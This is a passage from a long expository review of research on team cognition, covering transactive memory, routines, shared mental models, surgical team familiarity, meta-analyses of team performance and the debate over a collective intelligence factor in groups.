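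The experiment covers allocation but not the exchange of questions and answers, because partners studied in silence and took the test alone. In *Transactive Memory in Small Intimate Groups*, Barnier, Klein and Harris (2018) consider measuring genuine emergence, meaning memory that belongs to the pair and not just to its members, one of two core difficulties with Wegner's theory. Evidence from everyday life is also limited. *I remember where the galaxies are*, a study of how older couples describe their own arrangements, notes that researchers have paid far more attention to teams in organizations.

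### Radios

Work groups can talk while they work, so they can use all three processes. In an experiment by Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), people learned to assemble transistor radios either in groups or individually. A week later, everyone worked in same-sex groups of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. People who had trained in groups kept the same colleagues, while those trained individually joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

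To find out why, Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the groups. They looked for three signs of transactive memory: whether members specialized in different parts of the job, trusted one another's knowledge and coordinated their work smoothly. They attributed the benefit of group training mainly to transactive memory. Researchers later based a widely used questionnaire on the same three signs.

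Training together also lets people get to know one another, begin to feel like a team and practise working in a group, and any of these could explain the better radios. Kush (2016), in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*, cites an experiment that counts against practice as the explanation. Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1996) found that people lost the benefit when they moved to a different group, whereas they should have kept a general skill at teamwork.

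Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) tested the theory more directly by giving people written information about their colleagues' skills instead of training them together. According to Kush, groups can develop an effective transactive memory from such information alone. A written directory can therefore at least partly replace shared experience, as assigned topics may have done for the strangers in the couples experiment. The method only works if somebody can measure the relevant skills and write them down, which is manageable for a radio kit but much harder for everything a senior surgeon or engineer has learned in twenty years.

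Kush replicated the effect of shared training with 68 three-person groups that built electrical circuits. Groups that trained together made fewer errors, and their stronger transactive memory accounted for the difference.

### Turnover and changed roles

A directory describes particular people, so it may cause errors when one of them leaves. Lewis, Belliveau, Herndon and Keller (2007) compared three kinds of groups on an assembly task: groups whose members had all worked together before, groups of strangers, and groups in which a newcomer had replaced one original member. The groups with a newcomer did worst, even worse than the strangers. According to Kush's summary, the remaining members kept the old division of work and assumed that the newcomer would do the departed member's part.

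Lewis and Herndon report that these groups used their knowledge poorly rather than lacking it. When the researchers coached them to pause and think about what each person knew, the problem disappeared, and the groups with a newcomer outperformed groups whose membership had not changed.

*The Effects of Manipulating Salience of Expertise and Membership Change*, a dissertation, describes three problems that new membership could cause. Experts may be unsure whether they are still the best informed in the new group, and so may stop concentrating on their own topics. Members who don't know who the expert is may all memorize the same material. They may also fail to defer to the person who knows the material best when the group recalls it.

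In the circuit experiment, turnover harmed groups with a weak transactive memory, unless they also changed who did which part of the job. Groups with a strong transactive memory suffered less. Kush had expected the opposite, because members of these groups depended on each other most. The result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that an established group can do worse than strangers after losing one member. One possible explanation, which neither experiment settles, is that a strong system helps a group work out where a newcomer fits if the members stop to consider the question.

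A group's performance also depends on its pattern of communication. In an experiment described by Kush and later published by Argote, Aven and Kush, 109 groups of four solved problems by text message. In centralized groups, one member had more connections than the rest, while in decentralized groups the connections were more even. In half of the groups, a newcomer replaced one member midway. Centralized groups did worse than decentralized ones when their membership was stable, but better when it changed. It made little difference whether the person who left was the central one. The researchers think a centralized structure makes each position's role clear, so a newcomer can step into it.

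Couples face an extreme form of turnover when they separate. Wegner and colleagues point out that each person becomes responsible for knowing everything the other used to handle. Neither is used to attending to those topics, and a new partner may expect a different division of responsibilities.

A group can also have an accurate directory and still get no answers. Lewis and Herndon cite a study of security professionals by Jarvenpaa and Majchrzak (2008), who argue that experts with conflicting goals may keep useful knowledge to themselves. Clear rules about who owns information and how others may pass it on can make them more willing to share. In the five-person example, if colleagues answer only half the requests, a member can reach about 2,490 items instead of 3,720. Some groups also coordinate well without a well-developed system. Majchrzak and colleagues (2007) describe improvised emergency-response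 groups that did so even though their goals and membership kept changing.

### One member with the whole directory

In the theory's ideal group, everyone has the same complete directory of who knows what. Real groups rarely achieve this, and keeping everyone up to date takes time. In *The Catalyst Effect*, Mell, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel (2013) asked whether a group with only part of that knowledge would do better to concentrate it in one person.

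In one study, 112 teams of three students acted as business consultants. Each team had fifteen minutes to rank five planned products by profit for each of two companies. Five departments had each supplied one relevant fact about every product, and a team had to combine all five facts to judge a product correctly.

One of the products was a flavoured mineral water. Finance expected to sell 50 million bottles at a profit of 1.50 euros each, or 75 million euros. Research and development reported that 10 million bottles would need 25,000 litres of syrup, and production reported that the suppliers could deliver only 100,000 litres, enough for 40 million bottles. Market research thought that demand could be 25 percent higher than forecast, but the syrup shortage made this irrelevant. The legal department expected to pay 5 million euros to settle a dispute. The true profit was therefore 40 million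 × 1.50 − 5 million, or 55 million euros. Someone who knew only about the syrup contract could not have known that it ruled out a fifth of the expected sales.

In half the conditions, the researchers divided the facts by product, so one person had all five facts about the water. In the other half, they divided them by department, so no one could work out the profit alone. Every team also received five directory entries, each naming the member with extra information on some topic. The researchers either gave all five entries to one member or spread them across the team.

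| Facts divided by | Directory | Average score (0 to 24) | Questions aimed at specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | With one member | 12.00 | 5.86 |
| Product | Spread across the team | 13.69 | 5.69 |
| Department | With one member | 11.00 | 8.11 |
| Department | Spread across the team | 8.62 | 5.03 |

A team that ranked the products at random would score 8 on average. Teams with facts divided by department and a directory spread among members therefore did hardly better than guessing, although together they had everything they needed. Giving the whole directory to one member raised the average to 11.00. This result is encouraging but not strong, because the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. When the researchers divided the facts by product, teams with a spread-out directory did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

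Mell and colleagues expected the member with the full directory to see how much the others knew, ask them for specific facts, and set an example they would follow. The recordings are consistent with this. Among teams whose facts were divided by department, those with a central directory made about 60 percent more requests for specific facts. Teams that made more of these requests discussed and combined more facts, and those teams ranked the products better. Everyone sat at one table and heard every question, so the effect may be weaker in teams that communicate privately.

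The researchers suggest that organizations with many specialists could have some people specialize in knowing who knows what. This would take less effort than teaching everyone the full directory, but they warn that these people might keep the knowledge to themselves to protect their advantage.

How the researchers divided the facts mattered more than who held the directory. Teams averaged 12.85 points when one person had all the facts about a product and 9.81 when those facts were spread among several people, even though the teams had the same facts overall. A person with all the facts about a product could often work out the answer alone and tell the others. Dividing the facts by department lowered scores by about five points when the directory was spread out, but by only one when it was central, because somebody was asking for the missing pieces.

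## Routines and shared mental models

The student consultants who ranked products had fifteen minutes to question one another, but a surgeon who has just nicked an artery needs a clamp within seconds and can't stop to ask who has one. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) cites research by Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, who noted that well-developed surgical teams can often carry out a procedure with very little talk.

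Such a team may be relying on a routine, a repeated pattern of action by several people, each of whom may know only their own part. The nurse who hands over the instruments has learned that a clamp follows this cut. The members may also have a shared mental model, a common understanding of the task and the team that lets them anticipate one another. With that understanding, a nurse who sees unexpected bleeding can work out what the surgeon will want and have it ready, even if this operation has never gone wrong in this way before.

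### Memory in a pattern of action

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines as an organization's memory, because an organization keeps its ability to do things largely by doing them. On a hospital ward that sends patients home every morning, for example, the doctor signs a form, which prompts the pharmacist to pack the medicines. When the medicines arrive, the nurse explains the doses and calls a porter. The nurse may have no idea how the pharmacist checks for dangerous combinations, and the pharmacist may never have seen the ward. They don't need a directory of who knows what either, because each action cues the next. Written instructions would preserve only part of the routine, since much of each person's skill is in recognizing the cue and making small adjustments that nobody has written down.

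In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people develop new routines in a laboratory by playing a card game, because real routines are hard to observe from the beginning. The game uses the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and clubs. One card lies in a target space and three others lie on the table, two of them face down. Each player holds one card that the partner can't see. The players take turns swapping the card in their hand for one on the table, trying to get the 2 of hearts into the target space in as few moves as possible. One player may swap with the target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the other only if they have the same number.

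Suppose the target is the 4 of clubs. Neither player can replace it directly with the 2 of hearts, which differs from it in both colour and number. They can get there in two ways:

- The number player puts down the 4 of hearts, and the colour player then replaces it with the 2 of hearts.
- The colour player puts down the 2 of clubs, and the number player then replaces it with the 2 of hearts.

The quicker way depends on what each player holds. The players are not allowed to talk, so each has to infer from their partner's moves which way the partner is trying to go.

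With practice, pairs played faster and their sequences of moves became more regular, with one player's move triggering the other's. They also used familiar sequences on deals where those sequences didn't fit. For example, if the colour player holds the 2 of clubs and the number player holds the 2 of hearts, the pair can finish in two moves. But a number player who is used to starting with the 4 of hearts may give up the winning card to look for the 4.

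Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player stores half of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things such as tying a knot. People use this memory fairly automatically and find it hard to put into words. If Cohen and Bacdayan are right, neither player has the whole routine in mind, and neither could easily explain it to a replacement.

Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with many pairs. Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, then used the game to study how early experience shapes later play. They trained two groups of players on different deals, each suited to one of the two ways of finishing, and then gave both groups the same deals. Each group tended to stay with the way it had learned first. Two teams can therefore handle the same problem differently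 simply because they met different problems earlier.

The ban on talking probably makes these pairs look more stubborn than a real team would be. Two nurses who notice that a procedure wastes time can discuss it and agree to change it. Huckman and Pisano point out that Nelson and Winter's routines also include the ways a firm changes its own operations, such as a regular review of what went wrong.

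### What members hold in common

Shared mental models should help teams mainly because members who understand the situation in similar ways can predict one another's responses, which lets them coordinate when they have little time or opportunity to talk (Lim and Klein, 2006). Researchers usually divide these models into knowledge of the equipment, the task, the members' roles and ways of interacting, and the skills and habits of particular teammates.

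A transactive memory system works best when members know different things, whereas a shared mental model consists of what they know in common. A good team can have both. A surgeon and an anaesthetist have different training, but they need the same understanding of how the operation will unfold and which events they must tell each other about.

Stable knowledge of this kind also differs from a picture of what is happening now. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, describe how a team builds this picture from its stable knowledge. Two pilots may both know what falling oil pressure means, but this helps them coordinate only if both have noticed the drop.

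DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) call measurement the "thorn in the side" of this research. In one common method, each member rates how closely pairs of concepts are related, and the researcher compares the ratings. For example, four concepts from air combat (airspeed, altitude, radar and weapons) form six pairs. If one person rates the pairs 7, 2, 6, 1, 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale and another rates them 6, 1, 7, 2, 2 and 6, their ratings have a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement about the pattern. This method measures how similar the ratings are but not whether they are accurate, so two people who both wrongly believe that radar has nothing to do with aiming a weapon would still be counted as agreeing on that pair.

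Mathieu and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, studied 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew a series of missions in a combat simulation on a personal computer. They used paired comparisons to measure agreement about the task separately from agreement about the team. Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together better and performed better. Once the researchers accounted for how well the pairs worked together, similar models had no further connection with performance. The theory predicts this result, since a common understanding should help a team only by improving what its members do together.

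However, the experiment had only 56 pairs, so an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.52. The researchers also measured similarity rather than manipulating it, so a third factor may have produced both the similar models and the good flying. For example, two quick learners would probably both come to understand the simulator correctly, so their models would be similar and they would also fly well.

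### Collective mind on carrier decks

An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people on foot. The crew follows many routines, but the wind, the sea and the state of each aircraft keep changing. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, used the term "collective mind" to explain how organizations that must be reliable almost continuously perform well. The term refers to a pattern of actions that people carefully fit to one another, which they called "heedful interrelating", and not to a mind separate from the crew.

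This pattern has three parts. Contribution is what each person does, representation is that person's understanding of how everyone's actions connect, and subordination is fitting one's own action to the needs of the whole system. For example, a deck handler about to wave a jet forward might picture another aircraft coming in to land and a crew still clearing the landing area. The handler would then hold the jet back for thirty seconds, even though waving it on would finish their own job sooner.

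Two handlers might give the same signals in the same order, one of them watching and the other not looking up. On a quiet day, their results would look the same. The care people take can rise or fall while the procedure stays the same, so Weick and Roberts locate collective mind in how people carry the procedure out. According to Huckman and Pisano, Weick and Roberts also think familiarity helps a team by making later learning easier through common experience, rather than by forming habits.

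Care is hard to measure separately from its results, which weakens this account. After a collision, an investigator can nearly always find a moment when somebody failed to take heed. The explanation can fit any outcome unless researchers rate how carefully a crew works before they know its accident record.

### Cognition as the interaction itself

Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive team cognition*, move further away from individual knowledge. They argue that team cognition is an activity rather than a property or a product, that researchers should measure it at the level of the team, and that it is inseparable from its context. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, a later statement of the theory, contrasts this with the traditional approach, which looks for team cognition in what individual members know and how that knowledge is distributed among them.

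The two approaches lead to different tests. Researchers who treat team cognition as knowledge give each member a questionnaire and compare the answers. Those who treat it as interaction might cut the radio link between two members during a task, then record who notices and how long the missing information takes to arrive by another route. The second test can identify a team whose members all answer the questionnaire correctly but never speak up.

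Mathieu's result is compatible with both approaches. Similar mental models were related to performance only through how the pairs worked together, which makes interaction the more direct cause, but the members' knowledge may have improved that interaction. Smooth interaction also isn't enough, since the engineers with the failing online service could answer every message promptly and still never mention the worn fan.

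### Surgeons at more than one hospital

If part of a surgeon's skill belongs to the team, the surgeon should do better at a familiar hospital than at an unfamiliar one. Huckman and Pisano could test this because many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania worked at several hospitals during the same period, while nurses and technicians generally worked at only one. Their data cover more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals.

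Huckman and Pisano describe a surgeon who lost 1 of 143 patients (0.7 percent) at one hospital and 5 of 74 (6.8 percent) at another. They chose this case because the difference was so stark, and it rests on only six deaths.

The statistical analysis, which is more informative, adjusts for how ill the patients were and relates each patient's risk of death to the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter. About 18 more operations at the same hospital (one standard deviation) were associated with a 0.34 percentage point lower risk of death, where the predicted risk was 1.8 percent. About ten more operations at other hospitals (also one standard deviation) were associated with a risk only 0.01 points lower. Controlling for the surgeon's and the hospital's earlier results hardly changed this pattern.

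The estimated benefit per operation was about sixteen times as large for a surgeon's practice at the same hospital as for practice elsewhere. The estimate for practice elsewhere is imprecise and, taken alone, doesn't rule out a benefit almost as large. Comparing the two directly is a better test, and the difference was statistically significant at the 3 percent level.

A surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may also get its best nurses and anaesthetists. When Huckman and Pisano adjusted for this influence using each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, the gap between the two kinds of practice shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), the published version of the study, therefore describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary. Even if familiarity explains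 the gap, it could be familiarity with the equipment and the building as well as the people. The data also can't be used to distinguish colleagues who learned to work together from those whose methods suited one another from the first day.

*Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) has stronger evidence that the people matter. Chen used Medicare claims for two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. One standard deviation more shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14 percent. She used unexpected emergency admissions, where the team a patient gets is close to random, because hospitals might otherwise save their most practised teams for particular patients.

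Her result doesn't show what the doctors gained from working together. They may have developed routines or a common understanding of the treatment, or learned whom to ask. Carnegie Mellon University reports research on trauma teams that points to the last explanation. Patients whose teams had a well-developed transactive memory system spent on average 1.9 fewer days in intensive care than those whose teams had a weak one.

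### How much time familiarity saves

Surgical deaths are rare, so many researchers measure the length of operations instead. In a study of joint replacements at one teaching hospital, researchers separated each person's own experience, the hospital's experience, and the team's experience of working together. Teams with more shared experience finished sooner, even after the researchers controlled for the other two kinds.

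Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time*, examined 33,374 operations of 890 types at a large American hospital. They defined two people's familiarity as the number of operations they had done together in the previous six months. Familiarity had the clearest effect for the two people who work most closely together, the surgeon and the scrub nurse, who handles the instruments at the surgeon's side. One standard deviation more familiarity between them shortened an operation by 1.9 to 3.7 minutes. Familiarity between the surgeon and the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, had a smaller effect that disappeared in the strictest analysis. Familiarity between the two nurses made no measurable difference.

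A nurse manager at this hospital chooses the nurses for each operation and may give a surgeon's difficult cases to the nurses who know that surgeon best. Tuzcuoglu and colleagues compared each staff member with their own average, which removes lasting differences in skill but not changes in skill over time. If a nurse was improving anyway while working with one surgeon, familiarity could look more valuable than it is.

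A few minutes per operation would add up to roughly 150 to 300 hours a year across these cases. The hospital could gain only part of that, because a nurse who works more often with one surgeon works less often with the others.

Replacing someone during an operation seems to add more time, but that evidence is harder to interpret. *Assessment of team dynamics and operative efficiency in hip and knee arthroplasty* covers 641 joint replacements. When circulating nurses changed over during the operation, the patient spent 19.6 more minutes in the room for a hip replacement and 14.0 more for a knee. Longer operations may have caused some of the changeovers, since they are more likely to last into the next nurse's shift.

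The benefits of familiarity may come early. In a French study of 8,546 operations by Stelzl and colleagues, complications fell markedly over a surgeon and assistant's first 15 operations together. In *Comment on "The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant"* (2025), Sheng, Zhan and colleagues warn that familiar pairs may have received easier cases. They also point out that the study left out pairs with more than 50 operations together. The study therefore can't show whether the benefit levels off or reverses. Huckman and Pisano cite other research in which groups improved with time together at first and then got worse.

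### Problems without a routine

Teams perform heart bypasses, joint replacements and airline landings often enough to build routines around them. In August 1949, by contrast, a crew of firefighters at Mann Gulch in Montana faced a problem they had not practised. A grass fire was moving uphill towards them faster than they could run. The foreman lit a second fire in the grass ahead, lay down in the ashes, where nothing was left to burn, and called to the others to join him. The foreman survived, but none of the others joined him, and thirteen of them died.

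Weick, who analysed the disaster, argues that a group can survive the breakdown of its usual organization if each member carries the whole group in mind and can take over any vacant role. This would help a crew that loses its leader or its radio, but it is less clear that it would have helped the men at Mann Gulch make sense of the second fire. They had no routine that included such a fire, and no common understanding from which to work out its purpose in the seconds available. The foreman knew what the fire was for but could not get the rest of the team to use it.

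Once the engineers with the failing online service have traced their problem, they can set an alarm that alerts the developer whenever a server runs hot. They will then find the next worn fan in minutes, even if nobody on duty remembers why the alarm is there. The alarm won't help with a fault whose connections nobody has yet worked out.

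## How much team cognition explains of team performance

Radio builders, student consultants and heart surgeons all seem to benefit from knowing their colleagues, but researchers measured the benefit in assembly errors, ranking points and deaths, which can't be averaged together. To compare such findings, researchers group directories, shared mental models and related ideas under the term "team cognition", meaning how a team's members organize and divide the knowledge they need. They calculate the correlation between team cognition and performance across the teams in each study. A meta-analysis then pools these correlations, giving more weight to larger studies.

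### Asking members about their own team

Experimenters who hand out the facts know who holds which, but nobody has such a list for a team in a company. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, therefore developed a questionnaire that works for any task. Each member rates 15 statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover the three signs that Liang and colleagues looked for on videotape: specialization, trust in one another's knowledge (which Lewis calls credibility) and coordination. One statement is about having little faith in the other members' expertise, so agreeing with it lowers the score. It is quoted in *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* (2015), which adapts the questionnaire.

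Lewis tested the questionnaire on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. Answers within each part are fairly consistent, with reliability above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, according to the UCSD Department of Psychiatry's guide *Transactive Memory System (TMS)*.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose the three engineers with the failing online service fill in the questionnaire. Each knows things the others don't, trusts the others and finds their meetings pleasant, so the team might average 4.5 out of 5. But all three may believe that heat is the building maintenance staff's job, so nobody will ask the technician about it. The questionnaire has no question about who knows about heat, so the score can't reflect this mistake.

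A direct measurement would take more work. The researcher would list the topics that matter, test each member on them, and ask each member to name the best-informed colleague on every topic. The results would show how much the team knows, how much its members' knowledge differs, whether they agree on who knows what, and whether they are right about it. The engineers would do well on the first three measures but would be wrong about who knows what.

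Lewis and Herndon call the questionnaire's three parts indirect signs of a transactive memory system, and argue that researchers can infer such a system only when all three appear together. For example, a team may coordinate well because of a strict schedule or a formal hierarchy, and a rising specialization score doesn't show that a directory is developing.

Wagner, in *An analysis of the Transactive Memory System construct and corresponding empirical research*, relabels results from the questionnaire as "functional communication and coordination". One study in Wagner's table covers top management in 99 firms, where the chief executive and one other manager gave most of the answers, so it is weak evidence of what a whole management team knows.

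Having team members compare concepts in pairs captures the structure of their knowledge better than asking for their opinions. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that all methods of measuring shared mental models predicted team performance, but only those that captured this structure predicted how well teams worked together. Members' opinions may therefore be good enough for forecasting which teams will do well, but they are much less useful for finding out why.

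### The first meta-analysis

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies covering 3,738 teams and found a correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so team cognition accounted for about 14 percent of the variance in performance.

That figure includes an upward correction. Questionnaires and performance scores contain random errors, which make correlations look weaker than they would be with perfect measurements. Meta-analysts correct for this by calculating

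ρ = r / √(r₁r₂),

where r is the observed correlation and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus observed an average correlation of 0.33, which corresponds to 11 percent of the variance. The corrected value is the better estimate of how team cognition itself relates to performance. A manager trying to predict results from actual questionnaires should expect something closer to the observed one.

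About half of the 14 percent of variance in performance that team cognition explains can also be predicted from cohesion (how attached members feel to their team) and the quality of the team's working processes. Those two together explained 11.6 percent of the variance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent. But if a common understanding helps mainly by improving how people work together, as Mathieu's flight-simulation study of pairs suggested, removing the effect of working processes also removes part of team cognition's benefit.

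The correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.31 for objective measures of performance, such as a simulation score or the number of targets destroyed, and 0.44 for ratings, such as those from a supervisor or the team itself. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that raters may give high marks to a team that merely looks well organized, or that objective scores may depend more on luck and other things outside the team's control.

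Fausett (2024), in *The Influence of Task Process and Task Structure on Transactive Memory Systems*, found an even larger gap. Transactive memory correlated with team outcomes at 0.65 when teams reported their own outcomes and at 0.34 when human observers judged them, which means it explained 42 percent of the variance in the first case and 12 percent in the second. The first explanation seems more natural here, because a team that has just won a contract is likely to say that it trusted its experts and coordinated well. Success has then produced the high transactive memory score.

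*Empirical perspectives of transactive memory systems* (2020), another meta-analysis, reports that how researchers measure transactive memory makes no difference to its relationship with outcomes. This doesn't contradict Fausett, who compared ways of measuring the outcomes. The newest meta-analysis of transactive memory and team outcomes, from 2026, is titled *Measurement Matters*.

Flattering self-reports can't account for everything, though. In the 2010 meta-analysis, transactive memory still had a correlation of 0.42 with objective performance.

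### A ranking that reversed

In 2017, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues continued the earlier paper with *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, which nearly doubled the number of studies to 128. The overall correlation hardly changed, but the kind of team cognition that had been the weaker predictor of performance was now the stronger one.

| Corrected correlation with performance | 2010 | 2017 |
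|---|---|---|
| All team cognition | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Knowledge held in common, as in shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Divided knowledge, as in transactive memory | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The newer studies must have found quite different results from the older ones to move the averages this far. Based on the number of teams in each analysis, and assuming the older studies kept their original values, the average observed correlation for divided knowledge was about 0.17 in the added studies, compared with 0.37 in the older ones. For knowledge held in common, it was about 0.37 in the added studies, compared with 0.28 in the older ones.

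Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialized and more scattered, so they now depend more on a common understanding of the task. They cite a study of combat teams in which agreement on goals mattered more than specialized expertise. Teams may well have changed, but the mix of tasks, questionnaires and performance measures that researchers chose may have changed too. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the kind of knowledge from how researchers usually measure it. Many studies of transactive memory use Lewis's questionnaire, while studies of shared mental models often use paired comparisons.

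The paper's text and table also give different numbers of correlations for each of the two new figures. Fausett's later overall estimate for transactive memory and team outcomes is 0.44, well above 0.29, though the self-reported outcomes helped raise it. The 2017 ranking is therefore weak evidence that a shared understanding matters more than a good directory of who knows what. The finding that both are positively related to performance is much more secure.

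### What a correlation of 0.35 means

Suppose teams average 60 points on a task, with a standard deviation of 10. With a correlation of 0.35 between cognition and score, a team whose cognition is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 63.5. Scores among teams with equally good cognition would still have a standard deviation of about 9.4 points, so knowing a team's cognition narrows the range of likely scores only a little.

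The same correlation means that, if both measures follow a bell curve, the team with better cognition in a randomly chosen pair will perform better about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That difference is useful to an organization with hundreds of teams, but it is too small to reliably predict which team in a particular pair will perform better.

The correlation also varies widely between settings. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.39 for the average. Their 80 percent credibility interval, which describes how much the true correlation varies across kinds of study, is wider, at 0.16 to 0.55. About a tenth of true correlations should lie below that range and another tenth above it. At the bottom of the range, team cognition would account for less than 3 percent of the variance in performance, and the bet would win about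 55 percent of the time. At the top, those figures would be about 30 percent and 69 percent.

Chance and measurement error explain only about 42 percent of the variation between the studies' results. To explain the rest, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) analyzed 107 studies in *Conditioning team cognition*. They expected team cognition to matter most in teams with little else to hold them together, and the results partly supported this. The correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.41 in teams that depended heavily on outsiders and 0.32 in teams that did not. It was 0.35 in teams without a clear formal leader and 0.28 in teams with one.

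Other predictions failed. Teams whose members worked at different times had fewer chances to correct one another, so they should have relied more on a common understanding. But the correlation between team cognition and performance was only 0.22 for these teams, against 0.36 for teams that worked at the same time. The correlation was about the same for teams that had been together for years as for those together for hours. Researchers can be fairly confident that team cognition helps in most settings, but they can't yet predict where it will help a great deal.

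### Teams with the most varied knowledge

Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues (2019) combined 76 studies in *Transactive memory systems in context* and found that teams with more informational diversity, meaning more variety in members' knowledge and backgrounds, tend to have weaker transactive memory. Yet knowing who knows what should be most valuable in these teams. Gender diversity was also associated with weaker transactive memory, while effective leadership, more capable members and a volatile environment were associated with stronger transactive memory.

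The finding about informational diversity is a little surprising, because specialization raises a team's score on Lewis's questionnaire. A varied team ought to do well on that part, so any shortfall probably comes from credibility or coordination. People from the same field share a vocabulary and can tell a good answer from a bluff. A cardiologist judging a software developer lacks that advantage and may not know which questions to ask. The association doesn't prove that diversity weakens transactive memory, since organizations may assemble their most varied teams for unfamiliar problems or for short periods.

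Diverse teams with weaker transactive memory don't necessarily perform worse, since having more knowledge to draw on may outweigh the difficulty of finding it. But the result is evidence against assuming that a company can obtain broad knowledge simply by bringing many specialists together.

Niler and colleagues expected team cognition to be especially helpful when members came from different functions or disciplines. They found a correlation between team cognition and performance of 0.29 in such teams and 0.36 in teams of similar specialists. The difference is too uncertain to show that mixed teams benefit less, but it doesn't support the expectation that they benefit more.

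In their 2010 meta-analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted that transactive memory would matter most to teams whose main job is to combine information and reach a decision. But its correlation with performance was only 0.30 in those teams, compared with 0.47 in action teams such as combat crews and 0.54 in project teams such as engineering groups. The figure for decision-making teams is based on only six correlations, so more data could easily change the order. Even so, the evidence that transactive memory helps is thinnest for the kind of work in which people most need to combine what they know.

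Bachrach and colleagues also found that transactive memory was more closely related to performance in cultures where people accept large differences in power and feel strong loyalty to their own group. Results from teams in one country may therefore not apply well to teams in another.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

Team cognition is only one way to explain why some groups outperform others. A group might also have a general ability that affects how well it does on any task. Individuals seem to have one, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, g, which IQ tests aim to measure.

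In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) studied 699 people working in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, a single factor, which the researchers called c for collective intelligence, accounted for 43 percent of the variance in the groups' scores. It also predicted how well groups did on a separate task, playing checkers against a computer.

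The factor was only weakly related to the average or highest IQ among a group's members. It was higher in groups with more women, more equal turn-taking in conversation, and members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. If this is right, a group's ability depends heavily on how its members interact.

Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after three studies with 312 people. Members' IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in group intelligence. The studies found no support for the predicted effects of turn-taking or the number of women. Members' skill at reading emotions was related to their IQ, which might explain why that skill had seemed to make groups smarter.

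Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, questioned whether there is a general factor in group performance. They reanalysed earlier results and argued that such a factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups that made little effort could make it look as if a general ability existed.

For example, suppose that scores on five tasks are uncorrelated among 90 out of 100 groups, and that the other ten groups are bored and score two standard deviations lower on every task. Across all 100 groups, any two tasks then have a correlation of about 0.26, and a single factor accounts for about 41 percent of the variance. Without the bored groups, each task would account for 20 percent and there would be no general factor. So 43 percent is not by itself strong evidence of a general ability, although this example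 doesn't show that the groups in the original experiments were bored.

Woolley and her collaborators replied to Bates and Gupta with a far larger sample. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analysed 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The researchers again found a general factor, which predicted performance on tasks outside the original set. How groups collaborated predicted this factor better than members' individual skill did. The proportion of women still mattered, through members' social perceptiveness. This is a serious reply to Bates and Gupta, but it is less decisive against the argument about effort, since a group that doesn't try on the first five tasks may not try on the sixth either.

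In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) pooled the evidence on how well the collective intelligence factor predicts performance on tasks outside the original set. Across 857 groups, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on these tasks. In the 366 groups from studies that also measured members' IQ, average IQ correlated at 0.06. These figures favour Woolley's side, but Rowe and colleagues noted that about 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably. They recommended waiting for independent replications showing that the factor predicts performance beyond what members' own intelligence predicts.

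Averaging may partly explain the weak results for IQ. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of randomly formed groups of three have a standard deviation of less than 9. Students from a single university vary less than the general population, which narrows the range further. IQ could therefore strongly affect what a group can do and still explain little of the difference between the groups in an experiment.

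### Teams compared with teams

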